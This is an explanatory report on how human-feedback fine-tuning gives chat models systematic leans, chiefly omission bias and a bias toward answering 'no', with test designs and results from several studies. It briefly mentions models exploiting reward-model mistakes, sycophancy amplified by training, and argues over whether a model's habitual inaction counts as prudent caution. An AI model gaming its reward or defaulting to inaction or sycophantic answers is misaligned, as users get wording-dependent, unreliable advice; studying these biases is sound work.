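# Systematic biases introduced by human-feedback fine-tuning of language models

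## How human feedback changes a model, and what counts as a bias

A language model becomes a chat assistant through further training, part of which uses people's judgements of its answers as the signal. The resulting assistant can have systematic tendencies that its developers did not intend, such as favouring leaving things as they are or answering "no". 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, a news report on experiments at University College London, gives an example in which someone is on an important call while a roommate has a serious problem. A model that tends to answer "no" will do so whether the person asks if they should leave the call to help or if they should stay on the call rather than help. The first "no" means staying and the second means leaving, so the advice depends on how the question is worded.

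### From predicting text to preferred answers

Human-feedback training starts from a base model, a language model trained only to predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given a question, a base model may continue with an answer or with more questions, as on a school worksheet. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its base model GPT-3 into one that follows requests, and this procedure is still the easiest one to learn the steps from.

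Instruction tuning comes first. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 further on some 13,000 prompts paired with such answers. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but the text is now a request followed by a good answer. It learns to respond like an assistant, but not which of two passable answers is better, because every example is something to imitate.

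That information comes from comparisons. For each of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked four to nine answers, most of them written by the instruction-tuned model. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, each pair with a winner and a loser. Such records are called preference data. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

People are too slow to score every answer that a model produces in training, so the researchers fitted a reward model to stand in for them. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The link between the numbers and the contractors' choices is a formula:

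P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the two answers have equal scores, A has a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises that to 73%, and a two-point lead to 88%. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference in score between two answers to the same prompt, so adding ten points to every answer to one prompt would not change how well the model fits.

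The last step involves no human raters. For each prompt, the model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty keeps the model close to its instruction-tuned version, because without a restraint it ends up exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors preferred the finished model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons.

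Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of winning answers relative to losing ones. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a family of these methods, of which direct preference optimization is the best known. In this report, "human-feedback fine-tuning" covers training with or without a reward model, and a "chat model" is the model produced after all the fine-tuning.

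The formula can let raters' shared biases into the model because it treats their errors as random scatter around a true preference. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, argue that human mistakes are often systematic. Random errors largely cancel across a thousand raters, but a slight shared preference for answers that sound careful does not, so the reward model learns to treat a careful tone as quality. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists instructions, fatigue, culture and the design of the rating screen among the influences on such judgements, and notes that people may prefer a cautious answer where safety is at stake but dislike the same caution in casual conversation. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the conditions under which training makes this kind of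 preference stronger in the model than it was in the raters.

The raters need not be human, however. A developer can have a language model pick the better of two answers, or write the example answers for instruction tuning. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) observes that language models increasingly serve as proxies for human preference judgements, and many chat models, probably most, now come from some mixture of human and machine feedback. Comparing a chat model with its base model therefore can't by itself isolate the effect of human feedback. If the chat model answers "no" far more often, fine-tuning as a whole is the likely cause, but the source could equally be the human comparisons, the example answers or the machine-made comparisons. Attributing the difference to human feedback specifically requires further evidence, such as copies of the model saved between the stages, or the preference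 data. The study behind the roommate example, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2024), makes only the broader claim that the leans come from "fine-tuning models for chatbot applications".

### Omission bias, yes–no bias and positivity bias

Omission bias is the tendency to judge an outcome as worse when it results from action than when it results from inaction. In a medical example from *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026), a model advises letting an operation go ahead if it is already scheduled but advises against scheduling it if it is not, even though the patient and the risks are the same.

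Yes–no bias is a tendency to favour either "yes" or "no" regardless of what that answer would mean in the question. A model has this bias if it answers "no" to both "do you approve of this?" and "do you oppose this?" about the same act. A bias toward "no" is also called negation bias.

Positivity bias is a tendency to give more favourable ratings, descriptions or verdicts than the content supports. For example, a model might call a research proposal sound even though its design has a fatal flaw.

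Omission bias is easily confused with a lean toward "no", but the roommate example can separate them. A model with only omission bias would give coherent advice there, answering "no" to leaving the meeting and "yes" to staying. To expose the omission bias, the tester has to change which course counts as doing nothing. In the altered story from 404 Media, the meeting has not begun, the roommate is already asking for help, and the question is whether to go to the meeting. A model that recommends the meeting in the first story and helping the roommate in the second is favoring whatever is already under way.

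Even then, the answer word can interfere. In Lee and colleagues' test, "no" always means inaction, so a model that merely favours the word "no" will appear to favour inaction. Yes–no bias has a similar problem. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, points out that a single "yes" combines a verdict, a word and a position (whether the prompt prints that option first), and the model may be responding to any of the three.

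### Biased compared with what?

A tendency counts as a bias only relative to some standard, and researchers use three: logical consistency, people's answers, and the same model's answers before fine-tuning.

Consistency is the easiest to check. The tester asks the model to make the same decision twice, changing only one feature of the question's form, and checks whether both answers choose the same course. Huang calls two such questions a flip pair. The tester does not need to know the right answer, so a model can pass whether it favours or rejects assisted dying, as long as it takes the same position both times.

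A failed consistency test proves more when the two questions are closer to equivalent. Inconsistent answers are hard to defend when the questions swap "approve" for "oppose", but easier to defend in tests of omission bias. In Lee and colleagues' example, a driver has hit a deer and badly injured it. In one version, a friend will kill it humanely only if the driver says so; in the other, the friend will kill it unless the driver intervenes. Answering "no" both times means neither asking the friend to act nor stopping them, so the deer is left suffering in the first version and dies in the second. Lee and colleagues count that pair of answers as omission bias, but the answers conflict only if outcomes are all that matters. Someone who thinks that ordering a death takes a stronger justification than allowing one can consistently give both. Lee and colleagues say that their measure does not imply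 that either action or inaction is morally superior. It does detect advice that follows the default, which is useful to know whatever one's view of the ethics.

Consistency also misses any judgement that is lopsided in a stable way. A model that finds every research proposal sound, under every wording, passes.

The second standard is whether people lean the same way. According to 404 Media, rewording everyday dilemmas shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average between "yes" and "no", while the figures for four chat models ran from 9.8 to 33.7. The models' sensitivity to wording therefore goes beyond ordinary human inconsistency. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked nine chat models how winning or losing small sums would feel. Eight of them gave gains more weight than equal losses, whereas people in the same task rate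 the two about equally. There is no correct answer to how a chatbot should feel about losing five pounds, so without the human ratings it would be hard to call the models' answers biased.

People are a poor standard of good judgement. They also show omission bias, and according to Bhatt and Ivanova's *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, they tend to answer "yes" to yes–no questions regardless of the truth. A model with exactly the human amount of omission bias would still give advice that depends on which option is the default. Any departure from human judgement is an error in a model that stands in for survey participants, even a departure toward better reasoning, but it may be an improvement in a model that gives advice. Less bias is not always better, however. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that people's mental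 shortcuts often succeed, and that keeping one in a model could be justified by how well it works in practice.

The third standard, the base model, helps show where a lean came from. If the lean is absent before fine-tuning and present afterwards, fine-tuning is the likely cause. But base models have leans of their own, learned from a great deal of human writing, so they are not a neutral zero. *OptimismBench* (2026) scored base and chat versions of eleven models on how optimistic their forecasts were, with positive numbers for optimism. One base model of the Qwen family scored +14.6 and another −12.4. Fine-tuning moved the pessimistic one further from zero, to −21.4.

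A model can therefore pass by one standard and fail by another. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested whether language models can tell good research proposals from bad ones. The chat version of one model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, recognised 92.8% of the proposals labelled high in soundness and only 19.2% of those labelled low. Measured against the labels, that is a heavy lean toward approval. The base version scored 92.5% and 19.0%. Measured against the base model, there is next to nothing to report. Both results are right, because "is this model too kind?" and "did fine-tuning make it too kind?" are different questions. (Even the second result depends on the prompt. When the researchers told the models to judge harshly, both swung toward rejection, and the base version swung further: it recognised 3.4% of the good proposals, the chat version 17.2%.)

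### Why raters do not catch the contradiction

People dislike advisers who contradict themselves, but their feedback can enforce the standard of consistency only if they see the contradiction. Suppose one rater reads the question about leaving the meeting, with an answer like "no, finish the call and check on your roommate straight afterwards". The answer sounds measured and wins its comparison. Another rater, or the same one a week later, reads the question about staying, with the answer "no, your roommate needs you now", which wins because it sounds kind. The two answers contradict each other, but neither rater made a mistake, since each had only one of the conversations in view.

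Showing raters more answers at once would not help them spot inconsistencies between prompts. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors saw up to nine answers together, but all nine were to the same prompt. The later training steps don't compare answers across prompts either. The reward model's formula compares only answers to the same prompt, so it does not penalise high scores for "no" on both a question and its mirror image. In the final stage, each episode consists of one prompt, one answer and one reward.

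Maximilian Maier, who co-wrote the dilemma study, concluded in an interview with Dolan (2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*) that people's ratings of a model's answers are not enough to detect such biases. He said developers need methods from cognitive psychology that test for inconsistent responses. He also mentioned research in which people rated models' advice as slightly more moral and trustworthy than an expert ethicist's, so people can evidently rate a model's advice highly even when it is contradictory.

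None of this shows that raters *create* the lean toward "no". To do so, they would have to consistently choose answers containing "no" somewhat more often than the quality of those answers warrants, which can be checked only in the preference data. The lean could also have come from the base model's training data or from the example answers, in which case the comparisons failed to remove it.

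## Testing for a preference for inaction and for "no"

Researchers usually test for omission bias in people with a short story that ends in a choice between acting and leaving things as they are. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave such stories to people and to four chat models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct). This is the published version of *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, the study behind the roommate example. Three of its experiments compared the models' answers with people's, and a fourth compared models with and without fine-tuning to look for the source of the biases.

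### Three experiments on people and models

Study 1 used 22 stories and 285 people from a representative US sample. Thirteen of the stories were moral dilemmas, in which a moral rule conflicts with doing the most good overall, such as whether to allow a medically assisted suicide or to blow the whistle on unethical practices. The other nine were collective action problems, in which self-interest conflicts with the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought. Some prompts told the model to advise a person facing the choice, and others told it to answer as a research participant would.

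In the moral dilemmas, the models chose inaction more often than people did. Dolan reports that the models favoured inaction whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule. Acting does break a rule in many familiar dilemmas, so strictness about rules may explain part of this preference, but it can't explain all of it.

In the collective action problems, the models were more altruistic than people, but figures from 404 Media suggest that this may partly be omission bias. In questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether it meant acting or not. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but when it meant doing nothing (staying in a job you hate that helps a lot of people, for example), they chose it 99.25% of the time on average. On these figures, all of the models' extra altruism comes from stories in which the altruistic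 choice was to do nothing, so a test made up only of such stories would make a passive model look altruistic.

In Study 2, a preregistered study with 474 people, Cheung and colleagues tested whether rewording the dilemmas in logically equivalent ways changed the answers. The omission bias reappeared. Most of the models, unlike the people, also leaned toward "no", so their advice flipped with the wording.

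Study 3, also preregistered, had 491 participants and used everyday problems adapted from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers whether they behaved badly. The topics included roommates, pregnancy and the family dog. The researchers asked about a behaviour and about its opposite. Both biases appeared again, and the models' gap between "yes" and "no" was two to seven times the gap in people. This makes it harder to attribute the results to the use of famous thought experiments, which probably appear many times in a model's training text.

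The main weakness is that the test used only 13 moral dilemmas. If a model switches its answer to one of them, its average moves by almost eight percentage points, and repeating each question a thousand times doesn't reduce that effect. Lee and colleagues argue that so few dilemmas make the estimates for individual models unreliable. Both biases also appeared in new dilemmas, which is better evidence for them than any single percentage.

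### Four versions of one story

Suppose a tester asks a model only whether to leave a call to help a roommate, and it answers "no" in 80% of trials. The model may put little weight on helping, favour continuing whatever is under way, or favour the word "no". One wording cannot distinguish these explanations because all three lead to the same answer. Adding more stories of the same form would measure their combined effect more precisely but would not separate them.

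The remedy is to write four versions of the story, independently varying whether helping is an action or an omission and whether "yes" or "no" means helping. The shares in this table are invented.

| Situation | Question | Answer that means helping | Share choosing to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| You are on the call (helping is an action) | Do you leave the call? | Yes | 0.20 |
| You are on the call (helping is an action) | Do you stay on the call? | No | 0.50 |
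| You are with your roommate (helping is an omission) | Do you stay with your roommate? | Yes | 0.60 |
| You are with your roommate (helping is an omission) | Do you leave to join the call? | No | 0.90 |

The tester calculates the omission effect by averaging over the answer words. The model helps in (0.60 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.75 of trials when helping means doing nothing, and in (0.20 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.35 when it means acting, so the omission effect is 0.40. A lean toward "no" doesn't distort this figure, because it raises one rate in each average and lowers the other.

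To get the "no" effect, the tester averages over the situations instead. The model helps in (0.50 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.70 of trials when "no" means helping and in (0.20 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.40 when "yes" means helping, a difference of 0.30. The average of all four shares, 0.55, is the model's overall readiness to help. A more altruistic model would have higher shares in all four versions, but both effects could stay the same.

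The four shares are worth reporting as well as the two effects, because an average can hide differences between situations. In this example the "no" effect is 0.30 in both situations, but the average would also be 0.30 if the effect were 0.60 on the call and zero with the roommate.

A tester who used only two of the versions could find the same model severely biased or almost unbiased, depending on which two. In the first and last rows, the question is always about the action (leaving), so "no" always means inaction. The difference between those rows is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70, which is the omission effect plus the "no" effect. In the middle two rows, the question is always about the inaction (staying), and the difference is 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10, which is the omission effect minus the "no" effect.

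The stories also need to leave room for the model's answers to shift. A share of 99.25%, like the one in 404 Media's report, can hardly rise, so a second bias in the same direction would not be detectable. Stories on which the model is close to evenly split are more informative.

### Results from other models

Lee and colleagues built a much larger set of stories from 680 ambiguous dilemmas in the MoralChoice collection. They had a language model rewrite each dilemma as a pair of stories with opposite defaults, like the two about the injured deer. A second language model answered every pair from five philosophical viewpoints: utilitarianism, Kantian duty, virtue ethics, care ethics and contractualism. The researchers kept the 218 pairs on which at least one viewpoint consistently favoured one outcome and at least one other consistently favoured the opposite.

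Eight chat models answered these pairs without being assigned a philosophical viewpoint. The table's last column is the share answering "no" twice minus the share answering "yes" twice.

| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome both times | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.550 | 0.009 | 0.440 | +0.541 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.491 | 0.050 | 0.459 | +0.441 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.450 | 0.023 | 0.528 | +0.427 |
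| Gemma-3-27B | 0.298 | 0.046 | 0.656 | +0.252 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.274 | 0.084 | 0.642 | +0.190 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.165 | 0.014 | 0.821 | +0.151 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.110 | 0.046 | 0.844 | +0.064 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 0.063 | 0.227 | 0.710 | −0.164 |

Lee and colleagues always ask about the action, so the difference, like the 0.70 in the roommate example, is the sum of an omission effect and a "no" effect. Seven of the eight models lean toward inaction or "no". Gemini-2.0-flash leans toward action or "yes", so despite its low rate of double "no", it is less consistent than Llama-3.1-70B, the most consistent model.

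The larger model had the lower rate of double "no" in all three families. In the Llama family, the rate was 0.491 for the smaller model and 0.110 for the larger one. A study that reports a result for "Llama 3.1" without giving the size therefore omits important information. Lee and colleagues do not claim a general law, since the larger and smaller models may also differ in training.

The rates apply to hard cases and would overstate the problem in ordinary ones. Across the eight models, the average rate of double "no" was about 0.30 on the selected pairs, 0.17 on a random sample of all valid pairs, and 0.12 on a random sample of the pairs the researchers had discarded.

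Even in classic dilemmas, models don't always prefer inaction. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports how each model answered 1,000 requests for advice on each of two stories. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person rather than several. In the footbridge dilemma, stopping the trolley requires pushing a man to his death. GPT-4o answered "yes" to the lever 41.5% of the time and "no" 30.7% of the time, and gave no clear answer in the rest. It never answered "yes" to the push. "Yes" means acting in both stories, so neither omission bias nor a lean toward "no" can by itself explain the gap. GPT-4o's answers evidently depend on the kind of action, as many people's do. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini answered "yes" to the lever 99.2% of the time and to the push 40.1% of the time. However, no requests were reworded so that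 "yes" meant not acting, so the results can't show how much the word "yes" contributed.

The best evidence on newer models concerns the words "yes" and "no". Huang gave ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models 20 moral dilemmas, some of them from Cheung and colleagues, in which one option breaks a moral rule or sacrifices someone for the greater good. Huang compared how often a model endorsed that option when "yes" meant endorsing it and when "no" did. A model unaffected by the wording would score 0, and one that always answered "no" would score −1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off scored −0.91 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored −0.74, although both had more incomplete data than planned. These gaps are larger than any in Study 3, where the largest among the four models was 33.7 points, though the stories differ. Several newer models scored close to zero, including GPT-5.6-Luna without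 reasoning (−0.08) and Claude Sonnet 5 (+0.07 and +0.12 in two settings). Huang also shows that the form of the question can still affect a model that scores near zero in other ways.

There is less evidence on omission bias in the newest models. Huang's scores compare breaking a rule with keeping it, rather than action with inaction. Six of the eight models in Lee and colleagues' table were more than a year old when the results came out. The bias toward "no" has clearly persisted in some later models and weakened in others, but omission bias may not have changed in the same way.

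### Is favouring inaction a mistake?

Someone could accept all these figures but deny that they are evidence of a fault, because the view that doing harm is worse than allowing it can justify some pairs of "no" answers, as in the case of the injured deer.

That defence is weaker when acting harms nobody. In an example Lee and colleagues wrote to guide the rewriting, you are short of money and have promised to repay a debt to a relative who is now very successful. In one version, you decide whether to start the repayment. In the other, you decide whether to cancel a bank transfer you have scheduled for tomorrow. Someone who puts the promise first starts the repayment and lets the transfer go through, while someone who puts their own needs first doesn't start the repayment and cancels the transfer. Someone who answers "no" both times keeps the money in the first version and pays it in the second,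 and the distinction between doing and allowing harm does little to justify that combination.

Some of the double "no" answers may reflect a reasonable inference from the story. If you scheduled a transfer yourself, you have probably already thought it over and decided to pay. Defaults are often informative in this way in real life. If an operation is on the calendar, a doctor has presumably recommended it. Lee and colleagues guarded against one version of the problem by never making a boss or other superior the one about to act, since a model might then answer "no" out of deference. But they did allow plans that the person had made earlier.

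Another defence, which has limits, is that inaction is a sensible policy for an adviser. A chatbot gets only one side of a story, can't check the facts and won't live with the consequences, so perhaps it should err towards leaving things alone. But inaction can be the less cautious choice when the default is drastic. If a friend is about to kill an injured deer, the cautious course is arguably to stop them and think, and a model that says "no" to intervening lets an irreversible step go ahead. The defence also doesn't apply when the model is answering as a research participant, because it is then advising nobody. Dolan reports that the biases appeared across prompting methods.

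Lee and colleagues' attempts to reduce the bias provide some evidence that it does not reflect a principle. In their main test, the models had to answer "yes" or "no" without giving reasons. In one alternative, the model first stated its general moral position in a sentence, without using "yes", "no" or the verb from the question, and then applied it. The average rate of double "no" answers fell, and consistent answers became more common. Asking the model to think step by step had a similar effect. If the double "no" answers had come from a settled moral view, stating that view first should not have reduced them.

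Two other prompts, in which the model first gave a tentative answer, made the results worse. In one, the model then argued against that answer and answered again. In the other, it imagined the story with the default reversed. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that commits to an answer early then rationalises it. Even the helpful prompts produced more double "yes" answers, so part of the improvement came from replacing one inconsistency with another.

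A stronger objection from defenders of caution is that a careful adviser often declines to choose, and these tests tend to rule that out. Lee and colleagues instructed models not to refuse or hedge. When ChatGPT or Claude refused to answer in *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, the researchers then asked it to pick one of the options. When o1-mini could answer freely in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, it gave no clear "yes" or "no" to 40.5% of the footbridge requests. A forced choice shows which option a model picks when it has to, which may not be what a user sees in a long conversational reply.

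None of these defences explains an answer that reverses when the question is reworded. Someone who thinks that allowing harm is less bad than doing it, or that advisers should leave things alone, has a reason to recommend staying on the call however the question is worded. In the invented table, a consistently cautious adviser would have a low share of helping in the first two rows and a high share in the last two. Caution could account for the 0.40 but not for the 0.30.

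The best defense of the 0.30 is that a question hints at what the asker has in mind. Someone who asks "should I quit?" may be closer to quitting than someone who asks "should I stay?", and an adviser might want to push back a little in each case. But then two people in the same situation would get opposite advice, each steered away from the option they mentioned. This defense, too, fails when the model is answering as a participant, because there is no asker to push back against.

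## Finding out what in a yes/no question moves the answer

When a model's advice reverses with the wording of a question, the cause may be the answer word ("yes" or "no"), the order in which the prompt lists the options, or a preference for agreeing or disagreeing. These causes need different remedies. For example, alternating the order of the options cancels a preference for the last one, but not a preference for the word "no". Testers therefore have to find out which feature the model is responding to, and they can easily pick the wrong one.

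### One legal question in five forms

Survey designers try not to ask people whether they agree with a statement, because people tend to agree whatever it says, a tendency known as acquiescence. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether chat models do the same. Five models answered questions about legal documents in nine tasks, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. Some tasks required legal judgement, and others were mainly about language, such as deciding whether a sentence is a definition.

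Each question came in five forms. The neutral form offered two options, such as "Valid" and "Void" for a contract clause. The other four were yes/no questions: "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?", "Don't you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

In English, models rejected the first option ("Valid") more often when the question invited agreement, the opposite of what acquiescence would produce. When Braun turned the neutral question into a plain yes/no question, rejections rose by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. With "do you agree", they rose by 29% to 187%. German and Polish showed no clear pattern. In German, the plain yes/no question raised rejections by 220% in Mistral-Small-24B and lowered them by 24% in GPT-4o. But each of these languages had only one task, so the difference from English may come from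 the tasks.

These legal questions have right answers, so Braun could also check whether the shift made the models less accurate. Whether it did depended on the mistakes they were already making. In one task on confidentiality agreements, Mistral-Small-24B had wrongly accepted 40 statements, so rejecting more statements improved its accuracy. In a task on non-compete clauses, Llama-3.3-70B had wrongly accepted only nine, and rejecting more made it less accurate. A bias toward one answer can therefore raise a model's benchmark score, so measuring accuracy alone won't reveal it.

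Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no" whatever it means. The crucial evidence is the "disagree" question, where "no" means accepting the first option. Braun reports that "no" became more common in four of the five models, but compares it with how often each model chose the *second* option in the neutral form. It should be compared with the first. Llama-3.1-8B chose the first option in the neutral form 2,915 times out of 3,394. If the wording had made no difference, it would have answered "no" to the "disagree" question equally often. It did so 1,390 times, less than half as often. The other four models also answered "no" less often than they would have if the wording had made no difference.

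This table regroups Braun's English counts by meaning, which makes the pattern easier to see. Each figure is the share of answers that reject the first option.

| Model | Neutral question | "No" to the plain question | "No" to "do you agree?" | "Yes" to "do you disagree?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | 41% | 33% | 59% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 20% | 62% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 12% | 29% | 25% | 53% |
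| Llama-3.3-70B | 48% | 63% | 62% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 63% | 58% | 57% |

All five models rejected the first option more often in every yes/no form, including the one where rejecting it required a "yes", so a bias toward the word "no" can't explain the result. A consistent model would reject the first option equally often in the "agree" and "disagree" questions, and GPT-4o nearly does. The other four models rejected it 20 to 30 percentage points more often when doing so required a "yes", so on this comparison they lean toward "yes".

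Even that description may be wrong. Braun's example prompts all put "Yes" before "No", so the models may have favoured whichever answer came first. They may instead have favoured affirming the question, whatever word was used to do it. Or they may have handled "disagree" badly, since Braun used only one wording for each form. The counts don't separate these explanations because "yes" was always the affirmative answer and apparently always listed first.

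### Labels and positions

Options without the words "yes" and "no" have the same problem. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) re-examined an earlier study that gave models scenarios from the Moral Machine, an experiment about a self-driving car with failed brakes that must kill one group or another. The earlier study labelled the two outcomes "Case 1" and "Case 2" and inferred from the models' choices whom they would rather save. Oh and Demberg changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)" without changing the scenarios. Llama 2 7B then nearly always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and almost all its apparent preferences reversed.

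A model that always picks "(B)" should show no preferences, but it showed some because the earlier study had not balanced which options came under which label. The larger group was "Case 1" in 6,256 scenarios and "Case 2" in only 2,086, so a model that favoured one label would appear to have a preference about group size. The imbalance was worse for action and inaction. Across about 24,800 scenarios, one was always "Case 1" and the other was always "Case 2". In a test of omission bias, a model that mechanically picked one label would therefore get a perfect score for favouring either action or inaction.

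Oh and Demberg then balanced the scenarios and tested more models. An instruction-tuned version of OLMo, an open model, chose "Case 2" 99% of the time, and a version with further training on preference data chose it 96% of the time. The preference for "Case 2" was therefore present before the training on preference data. Without a result for the base model, it is unclear whether it began in pretraining or instruction tuning.

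To find out whether a model follows a label or a position, a tester can swap the two labels and leave the scenarios alone, then separately swap the scenarios and leave the labels alone. Mistral 7B changed its choice of scenario in 10% of cases when Oh and Demberg swapped the labels, and in 78% when they swapped the scenarios. This fits a preference for a position better than the preference for a label that they inferred. Both swaps attach each label to the other scenario, so a model that followed a label would have changed its choice both times. Mistral 7B mostly changed its choice only when the scenarios traded places, as a model that followed a position would.

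Llama-3.1-70B was the most consistent of the four models tested on the full set of prompts, but it gave the same answer to all 16 versions of a prompt in only 12.6% of cases. Some inconsistency is expected because the models chose their words with some randomness. Changing only the punctuation between the parts of the prompt altered 11% of this model's answers, while swapping the labels altered 37%.

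### Stance and bias in a flip pair

Huang's yes/no scores for ten recent models come from a larger set of tests designed to separate these influences. Some models ran at several reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations and 1.35 million separate requests. In each of the 20 dilemmas, "the greater-good course" means the option that breaks a moral rule or sacrifices someone.

The basic unit is the flip pair, and here its two questions differ in a single word: "Do you approve" of the course, or "do you oppose" it? Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses the greater-good course when "yes" means endorsing it, and p₋ the probability when "no" does. Then

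z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

The first quantity, z, is the model's stance, which runs from −1 (always against the greater-good course) to +1 (always for it). The second, b, is the bias, which is positive if the model leans toward "yes" and negative if it leans toward "no". A model that strongly favours the course might endorse it 95% of the time under both wordings, which gives z = 0.90 and b = 0. A model that answers "no" to everything has p₊ = 0 and p₋ = 1, so z = 0 and b = −1. Random answers give zero for both, so z = 0 alone is not enough to tell a model that is divided between two courses from one that ignores the question.

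In the invented roommate table, the questions about leaving the call and staying on it had helping rates of 0.20 and 0.50, so z = −0.30 and b = −0.30. This is the same "no" effect as before, with a sign to show its direction.

The two rates must be for answers that mean the same thing. A tester who subtracted the rate of "yes" to "oppose" from the rate of "yes" to "approve" would give the firm model a score of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 and call it severely biased, even though it never contradicted itself. Braun's comparison for the "disagree" question has a similar problem. Treating the "agree" and "disagree" questions as a flip pair gives b = 0.67 − 0.41 = +0.26 for Llama-3.1-8B.

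The method also assumes that "approve" and "oppose" are opposites. Someone with no view can truthfully answer "no" to both questions, which would look like a lean toward "no". Huang has some evidence against this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, both with reasoning off, were close to undecided on nearly all the dilemmas. If being undecided produced double "no" answers, both models should have leaned toward "no". Sonnet 4.5 did lean strongly that way, but GPT-5.4-mini had almost no lean.

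### The word and its place in the prompt

A flip pair reveals a lean toward "no" but not whether the word or its position causes it. Huang therefore ran each pair twice, once ending with an instruction to answer "yes or no" and once with "no or yes". Call the two resulting biases b(yes first) and b(no first). Then

word = ½ × [b(yes first) + b(no first)]

position = ½ × [b(yes first) − b(no first)]

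Swapping the options reverses the effect of a preference for a position but doesn't change the effect of a preference for the word. The position effect therefore cancels in the average of the two orders, leaving the word effect, and shows up in the difference between them. Adding the two terms gives b(yes first), the value that an ordinary test with "yes or no" at the end would produce.

This table shows the split for three models with reasoning off. The "no"-first column follows from the word and position terms. Small mismatches come from rounding.

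| Model | Bias with "yes" first | Word | Position | Bias with "no" first | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.49 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | −0.07 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.02 | +0.42 |

A negative position term means the model favors the last option. In Haiku 4.5, this bias was about as strong as the bias toward "no", so the two added together when "no" came last and almost cancelled when "yes" came last. A tester could therefore have found a severe bias or hardly any, depending on the order of the options.

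The effect of option order differs between models, and even between sets of labels. Both Gemini models favored the first option in the yes/no test, while every sizeable position effect in a Claude model was toward the last. The same model sometimes favored the opposite position when the labels changed. Testers therefore can't subtract a standard correction, and each test has to include both orders.

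The figures for Sonnet 4.5 need some caution because they use only 736 of 1,728 sets of answers. Each set contains four answers (two questions in two orders) and counts only if Huang's program could read all four as "yes" or "no". If the model tended to answer in some other way on particular dilemmas, the remaining sets are a skewed sample. Correcting for this is unlikely to eliminate an effect of −0.70, but it could change its size.

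### A preference for affirming

The word term is ambiguous too, because answering "yes" both produces a particular word and affirms what the question proposes. If a model tended to affirm things but avoid the word "yes", the two tendencies could cancel out, leaving the word term close to zero.

Huang separated the possible influences on the answer by having the models answer with letters. The prompt explains, for example, that "A" stands for yes and "B" for no. Each question has eight versions, which independently vary whether it uses "approve" or "oppose", which letter means yes, and which option comes first. Across the eight versions, each letter and each position stands for "yes" half the time, so neither can create an average lean toward affirming. A consistent model affirms one of "I approve" and "I oppose" and denies the other, so it affirms half the time whatever its view. Huang calls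 any remaining lean toward affirming "verdict attachment".

GPT-5.6-Luna, which had almost no bias on the yes/no pairs, scored +0.42 (95% interval +0.27 to +0.58). On this scale, zero means affirming half the time, and +0.42 means affirming about 71% of the time. The result held when Huang replaced the letters with numbers, plus and minus signs and other labels, and at three levels of reasoning, with scores from +0.16 to +0.42. Claude Sonnet 5 scored +0.26 and +0.32 in two settings, and GPT-5.4-mini scored +0.22. Verdict attachment looks a lot like human acquiescence, though Huang notes that it isn't flattery, since the prompts express no opinion for the model to agree with.

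Varying the letters matters because they also affect the answer. In the eleven dilemmas with complete data, Sonnet 4.5 leaned toward "B" by about 0.40. If "B" had always meant no, this would have looked like a preference for rejecting.

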